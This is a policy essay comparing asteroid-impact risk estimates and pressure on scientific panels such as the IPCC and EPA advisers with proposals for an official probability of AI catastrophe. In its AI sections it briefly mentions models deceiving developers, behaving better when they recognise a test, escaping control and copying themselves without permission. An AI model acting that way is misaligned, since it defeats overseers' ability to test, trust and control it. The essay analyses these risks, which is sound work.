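A telescope survey can change the estimated probability of an asteroid impact, but it can't change an asteroid's course. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an undiscovered asteroid of a certain size will hit the Earth this century, and a survey will find 90% of such asteroids. If it finds none on a collision course, which is by far the most likely result, the probability falls to about 1 in 100,000. There is a 9 in 100,000 chance that it finds one, which would raise the probability to nearly 100%. The average of the two probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, is still 1 in 10,000.

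A survey saves lives only if people act on its warnings. Stokes and colleagues acknowledge that a catalog doesn't eliminate the hazard, and they leave deflection methods out of their study. They count the expected loss from an asteroid as a benefit once a survey finds it. This is reasonable if governments could deflect any dangerous asteroid the survey found, or at least evacuate the impact area. If deflection worked only half the time and nobody could evacuate, the benefit would halve, and the small space telescope's benefit-cost ratio would fall from 3.3 to about 1.6.

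NASA showed in 2022 that deflection is possible when its DART spacecraft hit an asteroid about 150 meters wide and changed its orbit around a larger one. The National Research Council thought nuclear explosions could deflect objects up to a few kilometers wide but knew of no feasible defense against anything larger.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the Torino scale

Astronomers also publish probabilities for individual asteroids. They discovered 2024 YR4 in late December 2024 and calculated that it might hit the Earth in December 2032. The probability passed 1% on January 27, 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on February 18 and fell to 0.004% less than a week later.

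It is normal for an asteroid's estimated impact probability to rise before it drops to nearly zero. Suppose the first observations show only that an asteroid will cross somewhere on a line 100 Earth-widths long, with the Earth on it. The chance of impact is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 33 widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. As the line keeps shrinking, it almost always ends up missing the Earth, and the chance drops to nearly zero. The drop doesn't prove that the 3% estimate was wrong, since about 97 of every 100 asteroids with that probability should miss.

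The probability that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was better known than the damage it could do. Early estimates of its width ran from 40 to 90 meters. Impact energy rises with the cube of the width, so a 90-meter asteroid would have released about 11 times as much energy as a 40-meter one.

The Torino scale combines the chance of a collision with its energy in a single number from 0 to 10:

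- 0 means that the chance is practically zero or the object is too small to matter.
- 1 is a routine discovery that poses no unusual danger.
- 2 to 4 deserve astronomers' attention. Level 3 requires at least a 1% chance of local destruction, and level 4 at least a 1% chance of regional destruction.
- 5 to 7 are serious threats that are still uncertain.
- 8 to 10 are certain collisions, with local, regional or global effects.

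2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale. Apophis, which is several times as wide, reached level 4 in December 2004, when its estimated probability of hitting Earth in 2029 was 2.7%. Astronomers later ruled out that impact, and both asteroids are now at level 0. Each level has a published definition, unlike the "low" and "very low" in AI developers' risk reports.

Based on observations from spring 2025, 2024 YR4 also seemed to have a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. ScienceAlert reports that James Webb Space Telescope data from February 2026 reduced this to zero. NASA now says that the asteroid will safely pass the Moon and poses no significant threat to the Earth in 2032 or later. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, De Wit and colleagues (2026) warn that smaller asteroids often become too faint for ground-based telescopes before astronomers can determine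 whether they will hit. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) gives the example of a 10-meter object on the same path, for which only Webb could have ruled out an impact on Earth in time.

### What moved the money

A 1992 report to NASA recommended a search for asteroids more than a kilometer wide. In July 1994, pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left scars that people could see through telescopes for months. NASA did not make this asteroid search a goal until 1998, when Congress also wanted 90% of these asteroids found within ten years. NASA had found 90% of them by 2011.

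Stokes and colleagues describe the 2003 analysis as the basis for Congress's later directions, and a 2005 act required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020. But the National Research Council found in 2010 that the White House had never requested new money for this goal and Congress had never provided any.

The council made a different argument. It estimated that impacts kill slightly fewer than 100 people a year on average, which could seem trivial, and proposed treating the spending as insurance, with all the premiums going to prevention. It did not calculate the right premium, but considered what NASA could do with $10 million, $50 million or $250 million a year, according to Spaceflight Now, and left the choice to political leaders. At Posner's $2 million per life, 100 deaths a year come to $200 million, so a risk-neutral government could justify spending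 $250 million only if it also counted property damage. A risk-averse government could pay somewhat more, but the comparison with insurance doesn't show how much.

NASA's search budget grew to about $20 million by 2012, after President Obama announced a plan to send astronauts to an asteroid. In February 2013, an asteroid about 20 meters wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and flying glass injured more than a thousand people. John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, told Congress that the odds were small but that "it makes sense to take the risk seriously." The budget roughly doubled to $40 million by 2014.

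Congress learned little about the risk from the Chelyabinsk asteroid. The impact rates imply that one of that size reaches Earth about once a century, and it was far too small to be included in a search for asteroids at least 140 meters wide. The timing suggests that it helped raise the budget anyway, though NASA's plans for astronauts may have contributed too.

The space telescope took longer because NASA had no suitable way to pay for it. Scientists proposed an infrared telescope called NEOCam in a competition for planetary science missions, but NASA did not select it in early 2017. SpacePolicyOnline's *Space-Based Infrared Telescope for Planetary Defense Gets Boost from National Academies* explains that the surveys of scientific priorities that guide NASA's choices don't cover planetary defense, so such a mission had little chance of being selected. In June 2019, a National Academies committee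 concluded that a space-based infrared telescope was the best way to meet the 140-meter goal.

Later that year, NASA decided to build the telescope, now called NEO Surveyor, as a safety project. Thomas Zurbuchen, then head of NASA's science programs, told an advisory committee that the purpose was to learn whether an asteroid was "on a collision course", SpaceNews reports. In 2022, NASA committed to a cost of $1.2 billion and a launch by June 2028. The design closely resembles the $766 million option in the 2017 analysis. The benefits in the first five years would still be about twice the $1.2 billion cost, before adjusting for inflation. In May 2026, AAS Nova still listed the telescope's discoveries as a future prospect.

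### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could use the same arithmetic but has no data comparable to asteroid impact rates. Posner had this problem with bioterrorism. In a lecture reported by Reason, he put the cost of an attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion and compared it with $2 billion a year of government research. Without a known frequency of attacks, these figures show only that the research is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of such an attack by at least 1 in 500,000.

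Reports of small AI incidents may not provide the evidence needed to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Astronomers can check their estimates against small impacts because asteroids of all sizes follow the same physical laws. But the National Research Council warned that small and large asteroids may come from different parts of the asteroid belt, so the orbits of one group may be a poor guide to those of the other. A case of an AI model deceiving its developer in a minor task is a much weaker guide to the chance of a million deaths, because nobody has established how often such deception would lead to deaths on that scale.

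Scientists also agree on how an asteroid does harm. Its mass and speed determine the energy of the impact, and explosives tests show what a blast of a given strength does to buildings and people. Even so, the tsunami estimate changed by a factor of about 80. AI experts disagree about more basic matters, such as whether a very capable model would try to escape human control, so their loss estimates could change by much more.

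Finally, asteroid findings stay valid for longer than AI test results, partly because observing an asteroid doesn't change its orbit. Once astronomers know an orbit well, they can usually rule out an impact for the next century, and that result holds whatever governments do. Tests of AI models go out of date with each new release, criminals can switch to untested models, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than afterwards. An AI regulator would therefore have to keep paying for new tests to maintain the same protection, and could not count decades of benefits from one round of testing the way NASA's analysts did for their asteroid catalog.

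The case for studying a risk before paying to prevent it also applies to AI. NASA could justify a search costing hundreds of millions of dollars without knowing whether any asteroid was on a collision course, and it didn't have to pay for a deflection mission before finding one. An AI agency could make a similar case for research on how often safety tests miss dangerous abilities.

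## Pressure on scientific panels whose numbers affect regulation

When regulators use a panel's estimate, the companies and governments that gain or lose from it have a reason to influence it. They can try to choose the panel's members, edit its text or shut the panel down. The scientists themselves may understate a risk to avoid looking alarmist, or overstate it to protect the public. All of this has happened, though it is often hard to tell how much it changed the findings.

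### Government approval of IPCC summaries

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers, the short document that ministers and journalists use. The authors first revise a draft in response to governments' written comments. Delegates then meet the authors to go through it sentence by sentence, and the authors judge whether each change is consistent with the full report. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, explains that this check limits delegates but doesn't always stop them from making a sentence vaguer or deleting it.

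Governments approve IPCC summaries by consensus, so one country can block a sentence. If each of 195 delegations had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, about 86% of sentences would meet at least one objection. In practice, delegates often compromise. Chris Field, who co-chaired an IPCC working group, said that scientists can add findings to a summary or remove them, but governments can only remove them, according to the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014).

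The best-known deletions took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved a summary on ways to limit climate change. Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the work on the section about international cooperation, says in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that they removed almost 75% of it. A small group of delegates and authors settled the text in about two hours, starting at 11 p.m. Several of the delegates were also negotiators in the United Nations climate talks, and they rejected anything that conflicted with their countries' positions there.

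The working group's leaders did not dispute the deletions. They replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014) that governments had been unlikely to approve all the findings. They added that the authors had agreed to the final text and that the full report was unaffected, which Stavins had also said.

Delegates also removed graphs that grouped countries by income. Third World Resurgence reports that developing countries considered the method flawed and feared it would weaken their position in the climate talks. Marc Fleurbaey, who co-wrote the report, says in SpaceDaily's *IPCC must consider alternate policy views* that different groupings can be equally faithful to the data but have different political implications. Removing the graphs therefore did not clearly suppress a scientific finding.

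Governments plainly changed the 2014 summary, but the wider pattern is less alarming. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries. All eight grew during government review, by 17% to 53%. The section on international cooperation was an exception and shrank by 66%. (Stavins's figure is higher, probably because he started from a later draft.)

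A finding can also survive strong opposition. *Changing climate change* reports that in 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected to text linking warming to the total amount of carbon dioxide ever emitted. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapter had expected resistance and prepared for it while drafting it. Mach and colleagues found that the summary's text on the subject grew by 90%.

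Length is a crude measure, since delegates also lengthen a sentence when they add qualifications that weaken it. Field co-wrote the study and had helped run the working group whose summary it examined most closely, although anyone can check the word counts. The 2014 deletions did not affect the climate sensitivity range that US agencies had used to estimate the social cost of carbon.

### Caution among scientists

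In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and therefore demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

Part of their evidence comes from comparing old projections with what happened. In 2001, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than occurred, while the warming predictions in the next three, taken together, were about right.

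Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists who study the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. In February 1992, NASA scientists had warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. A warm end to the winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that IPCC scientists' best guesses often pointed to worse outcomes than the estimates they published.

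In 2007, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100. The projection left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets into the sea, because the models could not predict it reliably. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates as high as two meters. IPCC scientists had considered calling their range a probable lower bound. That label would have helped analysts use the range correctly, since an estimate that omits a known danger can serve as a minimum for the harm but not as its expected value.

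There is good evidence that the IPCC underestimated sea-level rise for a time, but weaker evidence that a dislike of drama was the reason. Several scientists who wrote the 2007 report said they had made the best judgment they could with the information they had. Brysse and colleagues accept that they reviewed few studies and that other explanations are possible. Climate researcher Alexis Berg, quoted in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, rejects the stronger claim that scientists completely missed the speed of climate change. Berg says their projections have been broadly consistent since the 1980s. An analyst who wanted to correct for scientists' caution would not know how large a correction to make.

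### Safety margins in chemical risk assessments

Regulators of chemicals often deliberately err in the opposite direction. EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) assesses how toxic chemicals are, and other regulators use its results to set limits. For most effects other than cancer, its scientists start with a dose that does little or no harm and divide it by safety factors. Suppose rats tolerate 10 mg of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day. The scientists would divide that by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives a limit of 0.1 mg per kilogram each day.

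This is a sensible way to choose a safe dose, but it doesn't show how many people would fall ill at 0.2 mg, and it could be that none would. For cancer, EPA usually publishes an upper estimate of the risk, and the true risk may be much lower.

Dudley, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, argues in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) that protective estimates are unfit for cost-benefit analysis. Such an analysis needs expected values, and protective estimates bias it in the same way as the worst-case analyses that OMB discourages. Dudley adds that "precise-sounding predictions" can hide both the uncertainty and the cautious assumptions behind them.

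Cautious assumptions also compound. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires that a model can help make a weapon, that someone tries to use it for that purpose and that the safeguards fail. If the best estimate for each step, given that the earlier steps have occurred, is 10%, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%. If an assessor raises each estimate to 30% to be safe, the probability becomes 2.7%. For a $10 trillion loss, the expected loss rises from $10 billion to $270 billion, although no single assumption looks extreme.

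Safety margins can also distort priorities, because they differ from one hazard to another. Suppose one rule would prevent 5 expected deaths and another would prevent 10, at the same cost. If safety margins inflate the first estimate tenfold and the second twofold, the rules appear to prevent 50 and 20 deaths, and the government picks the first rule even though it prevents fewer deaths.

Dudley's evidence that assessors build caution into their estimates is strong, because their methods call for it. An assessment may still not overstate the total harm, since it may leave out effects that nobody has studied. An agency can avoid much of the problem of built-in caution by asking assessors for the average estimate as well as the cautious one.

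IRIS has also faced outside pressure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2008 that the program had finished only four assessments in two years. The White House had given other agencies a larger role in reviewing drafts. One was the Defense Department, which could face cleanup costs if EPA found a chemical more dangerous than previously thought. The agencies' comments were secret, so outsiders could not tell whether they had changed the science. EPA began publishing such comments in 2009.

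Assessments can be delayed by scientific problems as well as by interference. EPA published a draft assessment of formaldehyde in 2010, and a National Academies committee found serious faults in its methods the next year. But EPA also suspended the assessment in 2018 under President Trump, resumed it in 2021 under President Biden, and finished it in 2024. In July 2025, EPA announced that it would close the research office that ran IRIS, the program responsible for the assessment.

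### EPA's air-quality advisers

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to consult the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a group of seven outside experts, when it reviews limits on common air pollutants. In 2017, EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees. It said this would guard against conflicts of interest, but it did not similarly bar people who worked for regulated companies. In 2018, EPA dismissed a larger panel of specialists who had been helping the committee review the limit on fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease.

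Members of the dismissed panel met anyway and published their own advice. The table shows what each group recommended for the annual limit, in micrograms per cubic meter of air.

| Year | Advisers | Recommended limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Most members of the official committee | 12 (no change) |
| 2019 | Members of the dismissed panel | 8–10 |
| 2022 | Majority of a newly appointed committee | 8–10 |
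| 2022 | Minority of the same committee | 10–11 |

EPA kept the limit at 12 in 2020. The Biden administration replaced the whole committee in 2021 and lowered the limit to 9 in 2024. The second Trump administration dismissed that committee in January 2025.

This is stronger evidence of influence than the IPCC deletions, because two groups reviewed much the same research in the same year and gave different advice. The choice of members apparently affected the result. However, the groups were recommending a limit, which depends partly on how much protection people should have, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have disagreed as much about how many people the particles kill.

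### The Energy Department's climate working group

In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists to write a critical review of mainstream climate science. The White House had recently dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, a federal report on climate change in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

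The group submitted a draft on May 27. Nine weeks later, EPA proposed to repeal its endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles depend on that finding. EPA argued mainly that it lacked legal authority, but also that the science was too uncertain. Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset* notes that the scientific argument relied heavily on the group's draft.

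The National Academies published a 135-page assessment that contradicted the group. It found that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*.

Two environmental groups sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires official advisory committees to hold open meetings, release their records and have balanced membership. In September 2025, the judge ruled that the act applied to the working group but declined to issue a preliminary injunction. A timeline by Harvard EELP, an environmental law program, reports that the judge found violations of all three requirements in the final judgment in January 2026. By then the group had disbanded. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the judge was satisfied that the Energy Department had made up for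 its secrecy by releasing the records, and dismissed EPA from the case for lack of evidence that it had violated the act.

EPA completed the repeal in February 2026 on the grounds that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, and that limits on new vehicles would be costly and futile because those vehicles contribute so little to climate change. It did not rely on the argument that climate science was too uncertain. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, point out that EPA's reasoning still depends on a scientific judgment about how much the emissions matter. They also object that EPA did not fully assess the costs and benefits.

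Wright's choice of members clearly shaped the group's report, but the effect of that choice on the repeal is harder to establish. EPA may have dropped the scientific argument because of the criticism and the lawsuit. It may also have preferred the legal argument because, as Harvard EELP notes, a court ruling that accepted it would prevent later administrations from regulating greenhouse gases under the Act.

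States, cities, and health and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April 2026, some of them asked EPA to reconsider, arguing that it had added technical analysis after public comment closed. Environmental and health groups sued over the procedure in June (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). In July, many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. They argued that EPA had replaced the working group's report with a new analysis based on undisclosed methods and data. Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) quotes their motion and criticizes it as a delaying tactic. By mid-August, the court had not set a schedule for the main written arguments, according to a 2026 post with the same title on Watts Up With That?, a blog critical of mainstream climate science.

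### Whether safeguards work

One safeguard is to keep the people who assess a risk apart from those who decide what to do about it. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group behind the 2014 summary, compares scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators in PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). This separation protected the IPCC's full report in 2014, so findings deleted from the summary remained in the chapters. The benefit is limited because few people read the chapters. Hughes reports that authors expect mainly reviewers, colleagues and students to read a whole chapter. But an agency's analysts can take a number from the chapters, and should if politicians have edited the summary.

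Complete separation from governments may weaken their sense of ownership of a panel's findings. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, explains that governments gain this sense by approving the IPCC's summaries. It has limits, though, as US delegates had joined in approving the summaries for decades before EPA proposed in 2025 to treat the science as too uncertain.

A panel can also publish each member's estimate. Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups are more cautious than individuals, and individual estimates of sea-level rise would have shown readers in 2007 that some experts expected much more than 0.59 meters. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect, and publishing named estimates could expose scientists to personal attacks. Industry critics vilified the climate scientist Ben Santer after the IPCC's 1995 report, and one ozone chemist thought this had made later authors more cautious.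 Publishing the estimates without names would reduce this risk, but readers couldn't check whether a member's estimate matched an employer's interests.

Disclosure of interests did little in Berlin, where the delegates openly said that they were negotiators and still deleted the text. Rules that exclude people with conflicts are stronger, but officials can use them to reshape a panel, as EPA's 2017 ban on grant holders shows. In 2020, a federal appeals court found that EPA had not adequately explained the ban, and EPA abandoned it. By then, the committee had given its advice on fine particles.

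Fixed methods make it harder for a panel to choose a technique for the answer it gives, but they can also preserve an old mistake. The IPCC traditionally relied on large computer models of ice sheets, and it had no agreed substitute when those models failed to match observations. A panel can reduce this problem by fixing its methods for one report and reviewing them before the next.

Outside review has the best record of improving the science. After the National Academies criticized the formaldehyde draft, EPA changed how IRIS selects and weighs studies, and later National Academies committees reported substantial progress. But reviewers usually can't force an agency to act. The dismissed air-quality panel did not persuade EPA to lower the limit in 2020. Four years later, under a different president, EPA chose a value within the range the panel had recommended.

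Courts can force an agency to act, but they often do so too late. The judgment against the climate working group came six months after EPA had used the group's draft. Open meetings and balanced membership would have been more useful while the group was still writing.

### Pressure on vague wording

A panel that describes a risk only in words still faces these pressures, because delegates can weaken words too, and readers may find the change harder to detect. If a panel changes "serious" to "significant", readers can't tell whether its estimate has changed, whereas they could see that a probability lowered from 10% to 5% had halved. The IPCC reduces this ambiguity by giving words such as "likely" numerical meanings.

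EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding shows how officials can use undefined words to justify a decision. Kranz and colleagues quote its description of the causal links behind climate change as "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted". No threshold separates a remote link from a close one, so critics can't use measurements to show that EPA was wrong to call these links remote. They can more easily challenge EPA's technical analysis of futility, because they can demand its data and recalculate its results.

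Numbers can also mislead. Readers who saw only the range of 0.18 to 0.59 meters would not have known that it left out faster ice flow. However, because the IPCC had published its earlier sea-level projection as a rate in millimeters a year, researchers could show that it was too low, which they could not have done if the panel had said only that the sea would keep rising. A probability of a rare catastrophe is much harder to check against events, but if a panel publishes one and later changes it, others can at least ask what new evidence led to the change.

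## Whether an official panel probability would help or mislead regulators

Two international bodies provide governments with assessments of AI's risks, and neither appears to have published a probability of catastrophe. If one did, a US agency could use it in a regulatory impact analysis, much as agencies used the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity to estimate the social cost of carbon. The agency would not have to choose its own baseline risk, but it would still have to estimate how much its rule would reduce that risk.

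### What the international bodies publish

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The writers don't recommend specific policies.

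The report comes closest to addressing the probability of a catastrophe in its section on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". Some consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the harm could be. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to act against people's intentions, and where people will deploy them.

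The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described three groups of experts: those who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who gave it a modest likelihood. The 2026 edition mentions only two. Readers can't tell whether opinions changed or the writers shortened the sentence.

The report does give probabilities for other events. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while skilled generalist forecasters put it at 8%. The report also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They range from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. The report calls all four plausible but doesn't say how likely each is.

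The second body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Minkara, of the UN's information center in Washington, says the panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and publish a report every year. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). A US agency might therefore be reluctant to rely on the panel's figures.

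The panel's job is to document scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so any probability it published would leave out some routes to catastrophe. Its first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, which "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The report gives no probability of such outcomes, but it does quote expert forecasts on economic questions, including a median estimate for US productivity growth in 2030, so the panel does not generally object to numbers based on expert judgment.

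Neither body seems to have explained in detail why it gives no probability of catastrophe. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the 2025 edition, comes closest to giving a reason. It noted that little research had assessed the risk of losing control, and that expert opinion could offer guidance but "cannot replace research". The 2026 edition still lists "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities.

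Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, gave a related reason for caution at a United Nations briefing in July. He said that AI's abilities might level off or grow very quickly, and that officials should look for decisions that hold up in every plausible scenario. He also said the panel leaves recommendations to a separate political forum because evidence gets distorted when people mix it with their preferences. The panel could still publish a probability, since that isn't a recommendation. But if the figure decided whether expensive rules passed a cost-benefit test, the panel would face much the same pressure as if it had recommended them.

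### Arguments for an official figure

An official probability would give agencies a common estimate. Without one, the Commerce Department might put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the health department might put the same risk at 5%. The government would then value the same protection fifty times more highly in one department's rule than in the other's.

Supporters can also borrow the main argument for the social cost of carbon, which is that officials may treat a harm as zero if it has no figure. Existing official statements don't provide one. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This means the probability is above zero, but it doesn't give an agency a number to multiply by the loss.

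Phillips-Robins argues that a published number is also easier to criticize and improve than a vague judgment. The 2026 safety report contains a good example, though not about catastrophe. It quoted experts who saw a 50% chance of AI solving 55% of the problems on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and the same chance of it solving 75% by 2030. By July 2026, the United Nations panel was reporting a top score of 88%. Because the experts gave numbers and dates, readers can see that they underestimated the pace of progress, which they could not have seen from a prediction of "major progress".

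Nobody can check a probability of catastrophe against outcomes until it is too late. A panel could partly make up for this by also forecasting events that would come earlier, such as an AI model copying itself to outside computers without permission. If these events happened much sooner than the panel expected, it would have a reason to revise its probability of catastrophe.

### Arguments against

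Making a panel's probability official wouldn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that forecasters of human extinction have neither a record of similar events nor a reliable theory. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues write that engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical standards of reliability, but computer scientists can't yet give numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harm.

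Without an agreed model, the figure would depend heavily on who was on the panel. Suppose 40 members each give a probability and the panel publishes the average. Replacing four members who say 1% with four who say 50% would raise the average by about 5 percentage points without any new evidence. The UN panel also covers subjects such as education, farming and journalism, so many of its members have no special knowledge of catastrophic risks. It would probably have to run an expert elicitation with outside specialists, and its choice of specialists would affect the figure just as much.

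A single figure can also hide disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' estimate was 3% and the forecasters' was 0.4%. The midpoint, 1.7%, represents neither group's view well.

People might also apply the figure to events it doesn't cover. California law's definition of a catastrophe can include an event that kills as few as 51 people. An analyst who multiplied the probability of a catastrophe under that definition by the loss from human extinction would enormously exaggerate the risk.

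Finally, supporters and opponents of a rule could each quote the figure as if it settled the argument. If a panel published a range of 1% to 10%, supporters could say that scientists had found a 10% chance of disaster, and opponents could say that scientists had put the risk as low as 1%. An administration that disliked regulation could cite the width of the range as a reason to use no number, much as Clark's 2025 memorandum cited uncertainty about the social cost of carbon.

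Most of these objections are much weaker against a probability published with a definition and the range of panel members' views than against one published alone. The lack of a model is a problem for both, but an agency that ignored the panel would still face it when deciding on a rule, because its officials would have to judge the risk themselves, usually with less expertise and less outside scrutiny.

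### Using "1% to 10% by 2050" in an analysis

Suppose a panel announces a 1% to 10% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people. An agency that wants to use this range to evaluate an AI testing rule that costs $2 billion a year still needs four pieces of information.

**Annual risk.** There are 24 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050. If the risk is the same every year, a total probability of p gives:

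yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/24)

Spread evenly over the period, the risk is about 0.042% a year at the low end of the range and 0.44% at the high end. If all of it falls in the first ten years, the yearly risk in that decade is about 2.4 times as high. If it all falls after 2040, a rule that expires in 2036 prevents none of it.

**Severity.** "At least a million" is a minimum. The agency needs the average number of deaths, which could be far higher.

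An agency considering a testing requirement needs to know the risk of catastrophe without it. If panel members expected governments to require testing anyway, their estimates already include some of the requirement's reduction in risk, so the baseline risk should be higher than the panel's published range.

**The rule's effect.** The range contains no information about how much of the risk testing would remove.

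Two analysts could fill these gaps differently and reach opposite results. In the table, both assume a steady risk and value each death at $10 million.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2050 | 1% | 10% |
| Yearly risk | 0.042% | 0.44% |
| Average deaths in a catastrophe | 10 million | 1 million |
| Expected loss per year | $42 billion | $44 billion |
| Share of the risk the rule removes | 10% | 2% |
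| Benefit per year | $4.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Net benefit per year | $2.2 billion | −$1.1 billion |

The analyst who chose the panel's lowest probability approves the rule and the one who chose its highest rejects it, though both can truthfully cite the panel. If they counted only American deaths, and those were 4% of the total, both would reject the rule.

The range also doesn't show how opinions are spread within it. If 36 of the 40 members say 1% and four say 10%, the average is 1.9%. If four say 1% and 36 say 10%, it is 9.1%. For a rule that removes a tenth of the risk of a million deaths, the benefit is about $0.8 billion a year in the first case and $4 billion in the second. The $2 billion rule would therefore fail in the first case and pass in the second, although the published range is the same.

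Regulators could still use the range to decide some cases. If a catastrophe would kill a million people and a rule would remove a tenth of the risk, the rule's benefit would be between $0.42 billion and $4.4 billion a year. The rule would pass a cost-benefit test at both ends of the range if it cost $200 million a year, and fail at both ends if it cost $10 billion a year.

### How officials and the public read probabilities

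A panel could avoid numbers by describing the risk in words, but research shows that people interpret such words very differently. In the best-known case, US intelligence analysts wrote in 1951 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

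Defining probability terms helps less than one might expect. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) tested the IPCC's vocabulary on members of the public in 24 countries. People read the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers matched the official meanings better when each sentence gave the numerical range beside the term, an easy improvement for an AI panel to copy.

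The IPCC's likelihood terms are also too coarse for rare disasters. "Very unlikely" covers 0% to 10%, which includes the whole hypothetical range of 1% to 10%. For a $10 trillion loss, the expected loss at the top of that range is $1 trillion. The lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0% to 1% and doesn't distinguish a risk of 1 in 200 from 1 in a billion.

Some evidence suggests that giving officials numerical probabilities makes them more careful. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who received verbal ones. However, when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse,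 especially among the least accurate. This is a reason to train the people who produce the estimates. The experiments used hypothetical decisions, so officials might behave differently when a real rule is at stake.

Panels may also worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that trust fell slightly when a figure was given with a numerical range, and fell more when the uncertainty was described in words. The examples tested included unemployment and migration statistics, which are much better measured than the risk of an AI catastrophe.

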